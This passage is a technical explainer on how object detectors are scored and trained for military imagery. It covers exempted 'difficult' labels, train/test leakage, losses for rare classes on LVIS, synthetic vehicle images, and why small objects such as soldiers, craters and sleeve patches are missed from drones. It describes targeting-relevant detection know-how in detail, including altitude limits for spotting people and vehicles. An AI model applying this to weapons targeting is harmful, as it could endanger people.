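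Many military targets fit that description, though. A dark line in a field may be recognisable as a trench only because it leads to a dugout, and a camouflaged soldier may be identifiable only because of the soldiers nearby. Suppose a test set shows 100 soldiers, and the annotators mark 40 of them, mostly camouflaged, as difficult. The detector finds 54 of the other 60 and 2 of the 40. Its published recall, which excludes the difficult soldiers, is 90 per cent, but its recall over all 100 is 56 per cent. If "camouflaged soldier" were a separate class and every example was marked difficult, the class would drop out of the mean just as the drone did. Readers can also easily overlook how many objects were exempted, because Everingham and Winn's table of object counts omits difficult objects.

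VisDrone also excludes whole regions from scoring. Each ground-truth box is marked 1 if it counts and 0 if it should be ignored, and detections inside ignored regions count neither for nor against the detector. A typical ignored region is a distant crowd in which nobody could label the people one by one. Without the exemption, correct detections of those people would count as false positives. VisDrone also leaves some rare classes of special vehicle, such as forklift trucks and tankers, out of the score entirely.

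The same detector can get different scores on VisDrone depending on how the scoring software handles these exemptions. Ultralytics' converted version of the dataset drops the ignored regions from the labels. A correct box around a car in one of those regions would presumably count as a false positive, whereas the benchmark's own program would disregard it.

Annotators leave some objects unlabelled. Under the labelling guidelines of CAM2, a Purdue University project, they skip an object if they are unsure what it is, if it is very small, or if less than 10 to 20 per cent of it is visible. The guidelines are mostly copied from PASCAL VOC's 2007 rules. When annotators label an object and mark it "difficult", researchers can score it separately later. VisDrone's labels also record whether an object is unobstructed, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. Researchers cannot score skipped objects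 in this way, and a correct detection of one counts as a false positive.

### Training images that reappear in the test

Leakage between the training and test sets keeps hard objects in the score but makes them easy to detect, because the detector can memorize particular photographs during training. This memorization will not help it with new photographs.

The Kyiv project started from a public collection of 6,772 images, most of them copies or altered versions of one another. Cleaning with a script and by hand left 2,482. Антощук then added images from other public datasets, bringing the total to 3,299, but some duplicates still ended up in both the training and validation sets. They came to light because several detections, including one of a radar, had a confidence of 1.0, which Антощук calls impossible for a fairly trained model. The duplicates probably make the project's mAP figures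 of 69.5 and 72.4 per cent somewhat too high, but the project does not estimate by how much.

Developers often enlarge a dataset with blurred, noisy or darkened copies of its images. These copies are harmless if they stay in the training set, but they can end up outside it if developers add them before dividing the dataset. The Kyiv project appears to have divided its dataset first. Its enlarged dataset has 7,987 images, exactly the total produced by tripling 2,344 training images (71 per cent of the original 3,299) and leaving the other 955 unchanged.

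Rare classes are probably more exposed to leakage than common ones. A developer short of trench photographs will take them from every collection available, and the same few photographs may be in several. Suppose a test set has ten trenches, four of them in images that are also in the training set. The detector finds those four and one of the six new ones. A per-class table would show a recall of 50 per cent, but recall on the trenches the detector had never seen is 17 per cent.

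Video causes the same problem even without exact duplicates, because neighbouring frames at 25 frames per second show nearly the same scene. Each STORE video supplied about 41 frames on average. This did not inflate the published STORE scores, because those detectors were not trained on military images. But a detector trained and tested on a random split of STORE's frames would be tested largely on scenes from its training data. Keeping each video in one subset prevents this, and keeping each site in one subset is stricter.

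The ship study's division into blocks of tiles serves the same purpose, but imperfectly. To show the detector more examples of rare types, Goudemant and colleagues added extra tiles centred on individual ships, and some of these overlap a block from another subset. The three subsets contain 27,213 vessels in total, but the scenes contain only 23,739, which implies about 3,500 repeats. Only repeats between the training and test sets would inflate the test score. Blocks in different subsets can also come from the same scene, so some test tiles may show a different part of a harbour that the detector saw in training, in the same light.

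Splitting a dataset more strictly, by site, would remove more classes from the test. If all the trench photographs come from one training ground, they must all go into either the training set or the test set. If they go into the training set, the detector is never tested on trenches, and if they go into the test set, it fails because it was never trained on them. Dividing that site's photographs between the two sets gives trenches a score, but that score measures only how well the detector finds trenches at a site it was trained on.

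## Why classes with few training examples are learned badly

A detector will usually do worse on trenches than on tanks because its training set contained fewer trenches, even in a fair test with plenty of trenches at sites it has never seen. In training, researchers use the term "class imbalance" both for background outnumbering objects, which affects every class, and for some classes outnumbering others, which mainly harms the rare ones.

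### Objects against background

During training, a loss function turns the detector's errors into a number, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce that number. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which for each candidate box equals −log(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. For a box on empty ground, the right answer is "background".

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) estimates that single-pass detectors of the time evaluated about 100,000 candidates per image, with perhaps one object for every thousand pieces of background. Suppose a detector gives each of 100,000 background candidates a 99 per cent probability of being background, but gives the right class only a 10 per cent probability for each of 100 candidates on objects. Each background candidate has a loss of only about 0.01, but their total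 loss is about 1,005, compared with 230 for the objects. About four-fifths of the loss therefore comes from background that the detector already classifies correctly.

Focal loss shrinks the contribution of easy candidates:

FL = −(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. This setting divides the loss of each background candidate by 10,000 but reduces the loss of each object candidate only to 81 per cent of its original value. The total loss becomes 0.1 for background and 187 for objects.

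Focal loss weights each example only by how sure the detector is of the right answer. A trench and a tank that are scored equally badly get the same weight, and there may still be a hundred tanks for every trench. Focal loss therefore mainly corrects the first imbalance. It also helps rare classes somewhat, though indirectly, because a tank that already has a very low "trench" score does little to lower it further.

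### Common classes against rare ones

In a training set with 3,000 tanks and 30 engineering vehicles, every example raises the detector's score for its own class and lowers its scores for the others. Under cross-entropy, if the detector currently assigns probability p to a class, an example of that class raises the class's score in proportion to 1 − p, and an example of any other class lowers it in proportion to p (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*).

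In one pass through the data, the "engineering vehicle" score gets 30 pushes up from engineering vehicles and 3,000 pushes down from tanks alone. Suppose the detector can't yet tell the two apart, so it gives both the same probability p of being an engineering vehicle. The pushes balance when 30 × (1 − p) = 3,000 × p, so p is about 1 per cent. The detector then labels every engineering vehicle "tank" with 99 per cent confidence.

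That answer is right for the photograph collection, where 1 per cent of the 3,030 vehicles that look alike to the detector are engineering vehicles. But a unit preparing to cross a minefield may have far more than one engineering vehicle per hundred tanks.

The detector can avoid this by learning a feature that separates the classes, such as a mine plough. But it has only thirty examples, and if most of them show the front of the vehicle on the same muddy training ground, it may learn to recognise the mud instead. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) suggests a related difficulty: the features of a rare class may form a small, dense cluster inside the region that a common class occupies. Engineering vehicles built on tank hulls would be a likely example.

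Measurements support this explanation. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) added up the upward and downward pushes on each class during training on several imbalanced datasets. The ratio of upward to downward pushes was close to 1 for the most common classes and close to 0 for the rarest.

Because rare classes get low confidence scores, a threshold shared by all classes can also discard correct detections of them. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, tested a standard detector on a benchmark with more than a thousand classes. When they discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.05, AP was 0.8 per cent on the rarest classes, 12.1 on the middle group and 26.1 on the most frequent. Keeping every box raised these to 3.4, 20.9 and 27.9. Ultralytics' software applies a threshold of 0.25 by default, five times as high, so an operator would lose even more detections. AP on the rarest classes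 was still very low without a threshold, so the threshold explains only part of the failure.

These effects damage recall and precision differently:

- The downward pushes and the shared threshold lower recall for the rare class. They also lower precision for the common class, but only slightly: 30 engineering vehicles labelled "tank" among 3,000 correct boxes would take 1 per cent off it.
- Lack of variety can lower both for the rare class. A detector that has seen engineering vehicles only from the front will miss them from behind, and one that has learned the mud will put the label on muddy trucks.

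The number of examples doesn't fully explain how well a class is learned. In *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between a class's number of examples and its AP on PASCAL VOC (a correlation of −0.17). Potted plants and bottles had the lowest AP. AP was lower for classes whose examples varied a lot in appearance and higher for classes whose examples covered more total image area.

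But none of the twenty VOC classes is as scarce as engineering vehicles. Zhao and colleagues also tested COCO-LT, a version of COCO that leaves some classes with fewer than 20 training images. With ordinary cross-entropy, AP for those classes was zero, while mAP was 24.5 per cent. Scarcity seems to matter far more when a class has very few examples than when it has hundreds. That would fit the result for hydrants in the FLIR thermal dataset, which were detected poorly despite being plentiful.

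### LVIS, the benchmark for rare classes

Most research on this problem uses LVIS, whose current version has 1,203 classes of everyday objects and about 100,000 training images. *MosaicFusion* (2023) lists 337 classes as "rare" (1 to 10 training images), 461 as "common" (11 to 100) and 405 as "frequent" (more than 100). Annotators traced the outline of each object, so many papers report AP for outlines rather than boxes.

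Checking every image for every class would have been impractical with so many classes, so LVIS scores each class only on images that annotators have checked for it and ignores detections of that class elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues planned for the contest server to return only the overall mean, partly because AP is unstable for a class with few test examples. Averages for the three groups are a compromise between a single overall mean and a separate score for each class.

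The table gives recent box scores on LVIS, in per cent, for detectors trained in different ways. Zhao and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, with ordinary cross-entropy and with their own loss, which gives extra weight to classes whose examples are varied and cover little image area. *VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) lists scores for LLMDet and SAM3, two detectors that accept class names as text.

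| Detector | Trained on LVIS? | Rare | Common | Frequent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, cross-entropy | Yes | 1.1 | 16.1 | 30.9 | 19.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, weighted loss | Yes | 22.1 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| LLMDet (larger version) | No | 31.6 | 38.8 | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| SAM3 | No | 54.9 | 51.1 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The last two rows use a slightly different version of AP that limits the number of detections per class instead of per image, so only the large differences from the first two rows are meaningful. AP on rare classes is near zero only for the old detector with the ordinary loss, and SAM3's AP is almost the same on rare and frequent classes.

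LVIS defines "rare" by its own training set, which SAM3 did not use here, so an object with five photographs in LVIS may have thousands in SAM3's training data. SAM3's result therefore does not show that a detector can learn a class from ten images. Everyday objects are well covered on the web, but engineering vehicles and unit insignia probably are not, so a military developer can't count on the same result.

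### Repeating the rare images

The simplest remedy for a developer with a fixed dataset is to show the detector its rare images more often. In repeat-factor sampling, which Gupta and colleagues used on LVIS, a class that appears in a fraction f of the training images gets a repeat factor of

r = max(1, √(t/f))

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. With t = 0.001 and f = 0.0001, t/f is 10 and r is 3.2. In a set of 100,000 images, that class appears in ten, and the detector sees each of them about 3.2 times per pass, for 32 showings in all. Without the square root there would be 100. An image with several classes takes the highest factor among them, so repeating a photograph of one engineering vehicle and five tanks repeats the tanks as well.

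A developer can't simply copy the value of t to a small dataset. In a military set of 5,000 images, thirty images of engineering vehicles make up 0.6 per cent. If t is 0.1 per cent, the class is above the threshold, so its repeat factor is 1 and its images are not repeated. Raising t to 10 per cent would give a factor of about 4.

On LVIS, t = 0.001 raised AP on rare classes from 3.2 to 13.4 per cent and lowered it on frequent classes from 27.7 to 27.1. With t = 0.01, which repeats images more, both scores were worse, at 9.8 and 25.6. A cruder method, which picks a class at random and then an image containing it, reached 8.5 on rare classes and lowered AP on frequent classes by more than five points. Repetition makes up for the missing upward pushes, but it adds no new viewpoints or backgrounds, and Tan and colleagues warn that it has a high risk of overfitting, where the detector memorises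 the few images it has.

### Changing the loss

Equalization loss, which Tan and colleagues proposed, removes many of the downward pushes. It multiplies each class's term in the loss by a weight:

w = 1 − E × T × (1 − y)

Here E is 1 if the candidate lies on an object and 0 if it lies on background. T is 1 if the class is rarer than a threshold, and y is 1 if the candidate belongs to the class. The weight is zero only when the class is rare and the candidate lies on an object of another class. Training on a tank therefore no longer lowers the "engineering vehicle" score, but training on background, such as a bush, still does.

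Tan and colleagues also tried ignoring the training signal from background regions that lowers class scores. The detector produced many more false alarms, and AP on frequent classes fell from 25.1 to 23.1 per cent, but AP on rare classes rose from 11.3 to 12.5 per cent. Their explanation is that most false alarms for a rare class fall on images that nobody checked for that class, so LVIS doesn't count them, but it does count the extra correct boxes. A change can therefore improve the LVIS score on rare classes even if it would overwhelm an operator with false detections of trenches, and other reported gains on those classes may be inflated for the same reason.

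Seesaw loss weakens the pushes instead of removing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation*, multiply the effect of an example of class i on the score of another class j by M × C, where

M = (N_j / N_i)^0.8 if class i has more examples than class j, and otherwise 1

C = (σ_j / σ_i)² if the detector gives the wrong class j a higher probability than the right class i, and otherwise 1

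N is the number of examples seen so far, and σ is the detector's probability. With 30 engineering vehicles and 3,000 tanks, M is 0.025, which reduces each tank's downward push on the "engineering vehicle" score by a factor of up to 40. The factor C protects precision by restoring part of that push when the detector mistakes a tank for an engineering vehicle. For example, if the detector gives a tank a probability of 0.6 for "engineering vehicle" and 0.3 for "tank", C is 4.

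In the earlier example, where the detector can't tell the two vehicles apart, seesaw loss would raise the "engineering vehicle" score from 1 per cent to roughly 25 per cent, but every tank would get the same "engineering vehicle" score. Reweighting raises the scores of rare classes without adding any information about what they look like.

The next table shows results on LVIS from 2019 and 2020, given as AP for outlines, in per cent. The starting points differ because the results come from different detectors and versions of LVIS.

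| Remedy | Tested by | Rare classes | Frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-factor sampling | Gupta and colleagues | 3.2 → 13.4 | 27.7 → 27.1 |
| Focal loss | Tan and colleagues | 7.2 → 9.3 | 25.4 → 25.8 |
| Equalization loss | Tan and colleagues | 7.2 → 11.3 | 25.4 → 25.1 |
| Seesaw loss | Wang and colleagues | 0.8 → 18.1 | 30.7 → 31.2 |
| Seesaw loss added to repeat-factor sampling | Wang and colleagues | 16.6 → 20.6 | 30.6 → 31.1 |

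Every remedy raised AP on rare classes, and none lowered AP on frequent classes by more than 0.6 points. Most of the gain from Seesaw loss, which looks much the strongest remedy, was available without a new loss, since repeat-factor sampling alone raised the same detector's rare-class AP from 0.8 to 16.6. Focal loss helped least, but it also had less background to correct for in this test because the detector's first stage discards most of it.

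The gains can be much smaller on other data. When Zhao and colleagues tried seesaw loss on COCO-LT, AP for the rarest group rose only from 0 to 3.0 per cent. AP for the most common group fell by 0.6 points, and mAP fell from 24.5 to 23.9. A developer who looked only at mAP would have rejected seesaw loss, even though it improved AP for the rarest classes.

### Pasting objects into new scenes

Copy-paste augmentation cuts objects out of their photographs and pastes them into others. A rare vehicle then appears more often and against more backgrounds, but only from the viewpoints in the original photographs. Zhao and colleagues include it among the methods that have improved detection of rare classes, but they give no separate figures for how much it helps those classes or harms common ones. It would probably work better for vehicles than for trenches, since a trench is part of the ground and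 hard to cut out convincingly.

### Describing a class in words or pictures

An open-vocabulary detector has learned from large collections of images and text to compare what is in a box with a word or phrase. It therefore needs no fixed list of classes, and an operator can ask for "mine plough" without retraining it. Researchers test this on LVIS by withholding the labels of all 337 rare classes during training. *LV-OSD* (2026) describes this set-up and reports that an earlier detector, DK-DETR, scored 40.2 per cent on frequent classes and 22.2 per cent on rare ones.

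That gap has since closed in at least one case. *ExDet* (2026) reports 40.1 per cent on the withheld rare classes and 38.2 on the frequent ones. It improved on the detector it builds on for both groups, by 2.9 points on rare classes and 1.7 on frequent ones.

A few example pictures can replace the words, which might suit a sleeve patch that has no common name. This is close to few-shot detection, in which a detector must recognise a class from a handful of examples. *DETR-ViP* (2026), which uses example pictures, beat an earlier detector of the same kind on LVIS, with its largest gains outside the frequent classes. Against a different competitor, it gained 6.3 points on frequent classes but only 1.9 on rare ones.

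Liu and colleagues' system looks up stored images of the class an operator names and uses them, along with the name, to guide the detector. It raised LLMDet's AP on rare classes from 31.6 to 39.7 per cent. AP on frequent classes did not change, and AP on classes of intermediate frequency fell by half a point. SAM3 gained only 0.9 points on rare classes, perhaps because it could already recognise most of them.

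### Generating pictures of rare vehicles

Developers were making synthetic images of rare military objects before modern image generators existed. RarePlanes, a dataset by CosmiQ Works and the company AI.Reverie, combined satellite images, mostly of airfields, with computer-generated ones. In *You Only Look Once*, Chadda trained YOLOv5, from 2020, to classify the aircraft in RarePlanes by number of engines and type of propulsion. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was in the 90s for common types and markedly lower for less common ones, probably because they had too few examples. Chadda mentions synthetic images as a way to improve results on the rare types but gives no scores for that approach.

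*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, published in April 2026 by researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO, tested how well a detector can be trained with only 8 or 24 real photographs per class. The 15 classes were specific vehicles, such as the Leopard tank and the Fennek scout car. The researchers collected 959 photographs from the web and kept 449 of them for testing, 21 to 50 per class.

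The researchers first adapted FLUX.1, a text-to-image generator, to each class separately. An AI model captioned the real photographs, and the researchers trained a small set of extra weights on these pairs, leaving the generator's original weights unchanged. GPT-4 then wrote new scene descriptions, and each of the 15 adapted generators produced 150 images. An open-vocabulary detector, prompted with "military vehicle", drew the bounding boxes. Each image's class label came from the generator that made it, so nobody had to annotate the images by hand.

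Generated vehicles tended to face the camera even when the description specified another angle or a partly hidden vehicle, so the researchers made a second set using outlines from 3D models to fix the vehicle's shape and pose. They also used 150 ordinary 3D renderings per class. They trained RF-DETR on different mixtures, three times each with different random seeds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of mAP@0.5 on the real test photographs over the three runs.

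| Training images | 8 real photographs per class | 24 real photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% (± 3.0) | 83.1% (± 0.5) |
| Generated only | 48.8% (± 2.0) | 57.7% (± 2.0) |
| Real + generated | 70.9% (± 1.9) | 85.9% (± 1.1) |
| Real + generated from outlines | 76.0% (± 2.7) | 88.2% (± 1.9) |
| Real + 3D renderings | 77.8% (± 0.8) | 87.9% (± 0.5) |
| Real + generated + 3D renderings | 79.1% (± 0.6) | 88.4% (± 0.3) |
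| Real + generated from outlines + 3D renderings | 82.7% (± 1.1) | 89.3% (± 1.5) |

Generated images clearly helped when there were only eight real photographs, adding 8 points, or 13 with the outlines. With 24 photographs, they added 2.8 points, and any extra benefit from the outlines was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Generated images were a poor substitute for real ones, and 3D renderings alone were even worse, at 26.6 per cent.

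Adding 16 real photographs per class, 240 in total, raised mAP by 20.2 points, while the best mixture of 4,500 synthetic images raised it by 19.8, so a developer who can photograph the vehicles should do that first. The study also used more real data than the column headings suggest, because the researchers used another ten real photographs per class to choose the best version of each detector.

The study tested scarcity without imbalance, since all 15 classes had the same number of training images and no common class was pushing down the scores of a rare one. Its results therefore don't show how synthetic images would affect an imbalanced set. Adding 150 synthetic engineering vehicles to a set with 30 real ones and 3,000 tanks might help more than these results imply, because it would improve the ratio of engineering vehicles to tanks as well as the variety of examples. It might also cause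 more tanks to be mislabelled as engineering vehicles.

It also does not give AP for any single class, so AP may have fallen for some vehicles while the mean rose. The researchers caution that mAP may hide where errors come from. Because the scores hardly fell under stricter overlap thresholds, they infer that their detectors located vehicles well and that the gains came mainly from classifying them correctly. Locating the vehicles was fairly easy because most of the photographs were close-ups. The researchers expect military scenes to contain smaller and more distant vehicles, and flaws in the generated images may matter more there.

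## Why small objects are missed

More training examples help only if each object covers enough pixels for the detector to recognise it. Even when a drone flies low enough for each pixel to cover 1 centimetre of ground, a sleeve patch 8 centimetres wide spans only 8 pixels. Shrinking the image from 4,000 pixels wide to 640 reduces the patch to about 1.3 pixels. At that size, the patch's colour blends with the sleeve around it and any emblem disappears.

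### How many pixels a detector needs

Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, measured recall against object size on VisDrone, a civilian set of drone images. They defined size as the square root of the box's area after the image was resized for the network. Their YOLOv10 detector found 25 per cent of objects at 5.6 pixels, 50 per cent at 8.7 and 75 per cent at 14.3. The relationship was the same at every input resolution they tried, so a high-resolution camera does not help if the software discards the extra pixels when it resizes the image.

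A drone operator can turn a pixel requirement into a maximum altitude. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, searched for swimmers in drone images and used this formula for the image width they needed, in pixels:

width = 2h × tan(φ/2) × √(rec/obj)

Here h is the altitude in metres, φ is the camera's field of view, rec is the number of pixels the object must cover, and obj is the object's area in square metres. They set rec at 80 pixels, or 8.9 pixels a side for a square object. Becker and colleagues' detector found half the objects at almost exactly that size, so a detector may start to miss half the objects at the altitudes below. These altitudes are for a camera pointing straight down with a 65-degree field of view.

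| Object | Area | Highest altitude, full 3,840-pixel image | Highest altitude, image shrunk to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank hull, 7 × 3.5 m | 24.5 m² | 1,670 m | 278 m |
| Person lying flat, 0.3 × 1.6 m | 0.48 m² | 233 m | 39 m |
| Sleeve patch, 8 × 8 cm | 0.0064 m² | 27 m | 4.5 m |

The patch row is optimistic. A patch on an upright soldier's arm faces sideways, so an overhead camera sees it at a steep angle. Telling one army's patch from another's also surely takes more pixels than detecting a patch.

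Having too few pixels is only part of why small objects are missed. Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects and enlarged small ones to the same apparent size, so that both groups had about the same amount of detail. One detector found 82 per cent of the degraded large objects, down from 85 per cent at full resolution, but only 73 per cent of the enlarged small ones. They attribute this difference to small objects more often being partly hidden or crowded together. A sharper image would not close that part of the gap.

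### What happens inside the network

The network shrinks the image again during processing. For a 640-pixel input, a standard YOLO detector makes its predictions from three grids of features, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. Together they give the 8,400 candidate boxes described earlier. Each cell corresponds to 8 × 8 input pixels in the finest grid and 32 × 32 in the coarsest.

The 1.3-pixel patch fills less than 3 per cent of a cell in the finest grid, so the numbers in that cell will mostly reflect the sleeve, the arm and the ground behind them. The head of the network chooses a class using only those numbers, not the original pixels, so it cannot detect the patch if the patch has left no trace in them.

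Larger objects can have the same problem in a milder form. An object 16 pixels wide spans two cells of the finest grid but only half a cell of the coarsest. The early layers still hold its outline, but the object has merged with its surroundings by the time the deeper layers detect the patterns that distinguish classes. The neck of the network helps by combining the grids to keep some of the outline and some of the class patterns, but it can't restore detail that the resizing removed.

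Resizing alone can change the mix of object sizes a detector is tested on. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, a study of drone detection in photographs, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) sorted drones into four size categories before and after shrinking the images to 640 × 640 pixels. In LRDDv2, a public dataset of 16,396 drones, the share in the smallest category rose from 29 to 56 per cent.

### Why small boxes fail to match

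Even when the network detects a small object, the predicted box may overlap the true box too little for the detection to count. Suppose the predicted box is the right size but lies 3 pixels too far right and 3 pixels too low. For a 10 × 10 pixel object, the two boxes share 49 of the 151 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.32. For a 100 × 100 pixel object, they share 9,409 of 10,591, an IoU of 0.89.

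If a predicted square box is the right size but is shifted equally horizontally and vertically, the IoU stays at 0.5 or above only while the shift in each direction is less than about 18 per cent of the box's side. That allows a shift of about 18 pixels for a 100-pixel box and 1.8 pixels for a 10-pixel box. At a threshold of 0.75, the 10-pixel box can shift by only about 0.7 pixels in each direction.

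When the scoring program rejects the small box, it counts both a false positive and a missed object, though an operator would see a box touching the right target. Annotators make errors of this size too. If they leave a one-pixel margin around a 10 × 10 object, the ground-truth box is 12 × 12, and a detector that outlines the object perfectly gets an IoU of only 0.69. The same margin around a 100 × 100 object gives 0.96. Low AP on small objects therefore reflects both real misses and slightly misplaced boxes, and the misplaced boxes lower it more when the score averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95.

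The same arithmetic disrupts training. Many detectors start from preset boxes called anchors, and the training program uses IoU to decide which anchors count as examples of an object and which as background. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a common rule that counts an anchor as a positive example if its IoU is above 0.7 and as background if it is below 0.3. Increasing a box's diagonal shift from 1 pixel to 4 lowered IoU from 0.90 to 0.65 for an object 36 pixels wide, but from 0.53 to 0.06 for one 6 pixels wide.

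Many tiny objects have no anchor close enough to count as a positive training example. In AI-TOD, a set of aerial images whose objects average 12.8 pixels in size, Wang and colleagues found that the usual rule for matching anchors to objects gave each object fewer than one positive anchor on average. A class of small objects can therefore get too little training signal, like a rare class, even with thousands of labelled objects.

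Newer YOLO versions no longer use anchors, but they still use overlap to choose which candidates to train on. Non-maximum suppression also relies on overlap, to remove duplicate boxes. Two boxes on the same tiny object may overlap too little for either to be removed, and the extra box becomes a false alarm.

### Small objects in the STORE test

The best published evidence on military images comes from a comparison by TNO and its partners on STORE. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight detector families, six from the YOLO series and two based on DETR, on 10,683 labelled objects (5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles). The merged vehicle class includes T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled howitzers as well as civilian cars and vans.

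The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, in per cent, for one strong version of each family. It uses COCO's size categories, in which small objects are less than 32 × 32 pixels and large objects are more than 96 × 96. The last column shows how further training on VisDrone affects the detection of small objects.

| Detector | All | Small | Medium | Large | Small, after VisDrone training |
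|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 33.8 | 58.9 | 4.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 50.4 | 6.7 |
| YOLOv10 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 23.7 | 50.9 | 6.7 |
| YOLO11 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 53.4 | 6.1 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 55.2 | 6.7 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 15.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 54.9 | 8.1 |
| D-FINE | 13.8 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 50.9 | 6.6 |

(Liezenga and colleagues name YOLO-World as the best on medium-sized objects, so the 33.8 for YOLOv5 may be a misprint.)

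RT-DETR scored 54.9 per cent on large objects and 7.7 per cent on small ones. The differences between the eight detectors are tiny by comparison, so a buyer would gain far more from flying lower than from choosing the best detector. All eight reached an AP of at least 58 per cent on large people before any further training. On small objects seen from the air, none exceeded 10 per cent, with or without further training on VisDrone.

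Training on VisDrone raised RT-DETR's score on small objects from 7.7 to 8.1 per cent but lowered its score on large ones from 54.9 to 39.7 per cent.

None of these detectors was trained on military images, so one that was might do much better. Liezenga and colleagues recommend such training particularly for small objects and aerial views.

Viewpoint is also confounded with location. All the air images, 654 frames from 13 videos, come from Fontevraud in France, and all the ground images come from Kongsberg in Norway. Weather, background or the choice of vehicles could explain some of the difference between air and ground, and the test can't separate these from the effect of the camera's position.

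Leaving the gun barrel out of the box is more likely to make a detector miss a small tank under the scoring rules than a large one. In the earlier example, this omission gave an IoU of 0.67, whatever the size of the tank. If the hull is 60 × 30 pixels and the box is also one pixel off in each direction, IoU stays above 0.6. If the hull is 10 × 5 pixels, the same one-pixel error lowers IoU below 0.5, so the scoring program counts the tank as missed. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a lower IoU threshold might have given higher scores that meant more to an operator.

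### Artillery craters in satellite images

Size has a similar effect on the detection of ground features, which are more like trenches than vehicles are. *Researchers Use Deep Learning, VHR Satellite Imagery to Map Artillery Craters* (University of Maryland College of Information, 2023) describes a study by Duncan, Skakun and colleagues of farmland in eastern Ukraine, using 2014 satellite images in which each pixel covers half a metre. Their model, a U-Net, marks crater pixels instead of drawing boxes, so IoU between boxes does not affect the results.

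The per-crater figures measure whether the model found each crater, and the per-pixel figures measure how well it traced the crater's area and shape.

| | Recall, all craters | Recall, above 60 m² | Precision, all craters | Precision, above 60 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per crater | 55.9% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 72.1% |
| Per pixel | 67.1% | 80.3% | 39.2% | 44.9% |

Measured per crater, recall was 55.9 per cent overall and 33 points higher for craters above 60 square metres, so it must have been below 55.9 per cent for the smaller ones. Precision also improved with size, so small craters were harder to find and harder to tell from other marks in the fields.

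A crater of 60 square metres covers 240 pixels, equivalent to a square about 15 pixels wide. Craters can be as small as 10 to 30 square metres, according to NASA Harvest's *Locating Unexploded Ordnance in Ukraine Using Satellite Imagery*. A 10-square-metre crater covers only 40 pixels, equivalent to a square about 6 pixels wide. Becker and colleagues' detector found 75 per cent of objects at close to the larger of these sizes and 25 per cent at close to the smaller, though the tasks are so different that the match in sizes may be partly luck.

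The researchers ran the model over a separate area of 858 square kilometres, where it marked more than 22,000 craters covering 1.2 square kilometres in total. These craters average about 55 square metres, so many of them must fall in the size range where the model is less reliable.

### Higher input resolution and finer grids

The obvious remedy is to shrink the image less. Becker and colleagues trained the same YOLOv10 detector at several input sizes and compared it with tiling, which cuts the image into overlapping pieces and runs the detector on each. The table shows AP on VisDrone, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the processing time per image on a powerful desktop graphics card.

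| Method | AP, all objects | AP, objects under 16 pixels | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at 640 pixels | 22.9% | 6.9% | 4.8 |
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels | 33.7% | 14.9% | 6.3 |
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels | 38.5% | 19.5% | 10.7 |
| Standard tiling software | 31.5% | 13.4% | 36.4 |
| Whole image at 1,280 pixels, plus tiles | 35.0% | 18.5% | 49.9 |

Increasing the input size from 640 to 2,048 pixels nearly tripled AP on the smallest objects and roughly doubled the processing time. A typical VisDrone image is only about 1,360 pixels wide, so at 2,048 the software enlarges it. This spreads each object over more cells of the network's grids, though it adds no detail. Training at 2,560 pixels added one more point of overall AP, but running that detector at 3,072 added almost nothing.

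Increasing the resolution was also a better use of computing power than enlarging the network. The small YOLOv10 at 2,048 pixels scored 1.7 points higher than the medium version at 1,280 pixels, with slightly less computation.

Another option is to add a fourth, finer grid to the network. This grid, usually called P2, has 160 × 160 cells for a 640-pixel input, so each cell corresponds to 4 × 4 pixels. *Systematic Evaluation of YOLOv8 Variants for UAV-Based Object Detection* (Liu and Juang, 2026) compared adding P2 with doubling the input resolution, using VisDrone.

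| YOLOv8 (large version) | mAP@0.5 | AP, pedestrians | AP, bicycles | AP, cars | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels | 12.7% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 41.4% | 1× |
| 640 pixels, with P2 grid | 13.5% | 7.7% | 2.2% | 40.2% | 1.2× |
| 1,280 pixels | 15.9% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 39.8% | 4× |

The finer grid did not raise AP for bicycles, the weakest class, presumably because resizing had already removed the detail needed to detect them. Higher resolution nearly doubled their AP but cut the speed from about 30 frames per second to 8. Higher resolution also gave the larger total gain, but the finer grid gave a quarter of that gain for about a fifteenth of the extra computation. Liu and Juang's own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that resolution gives more benefit for the computation it adds.

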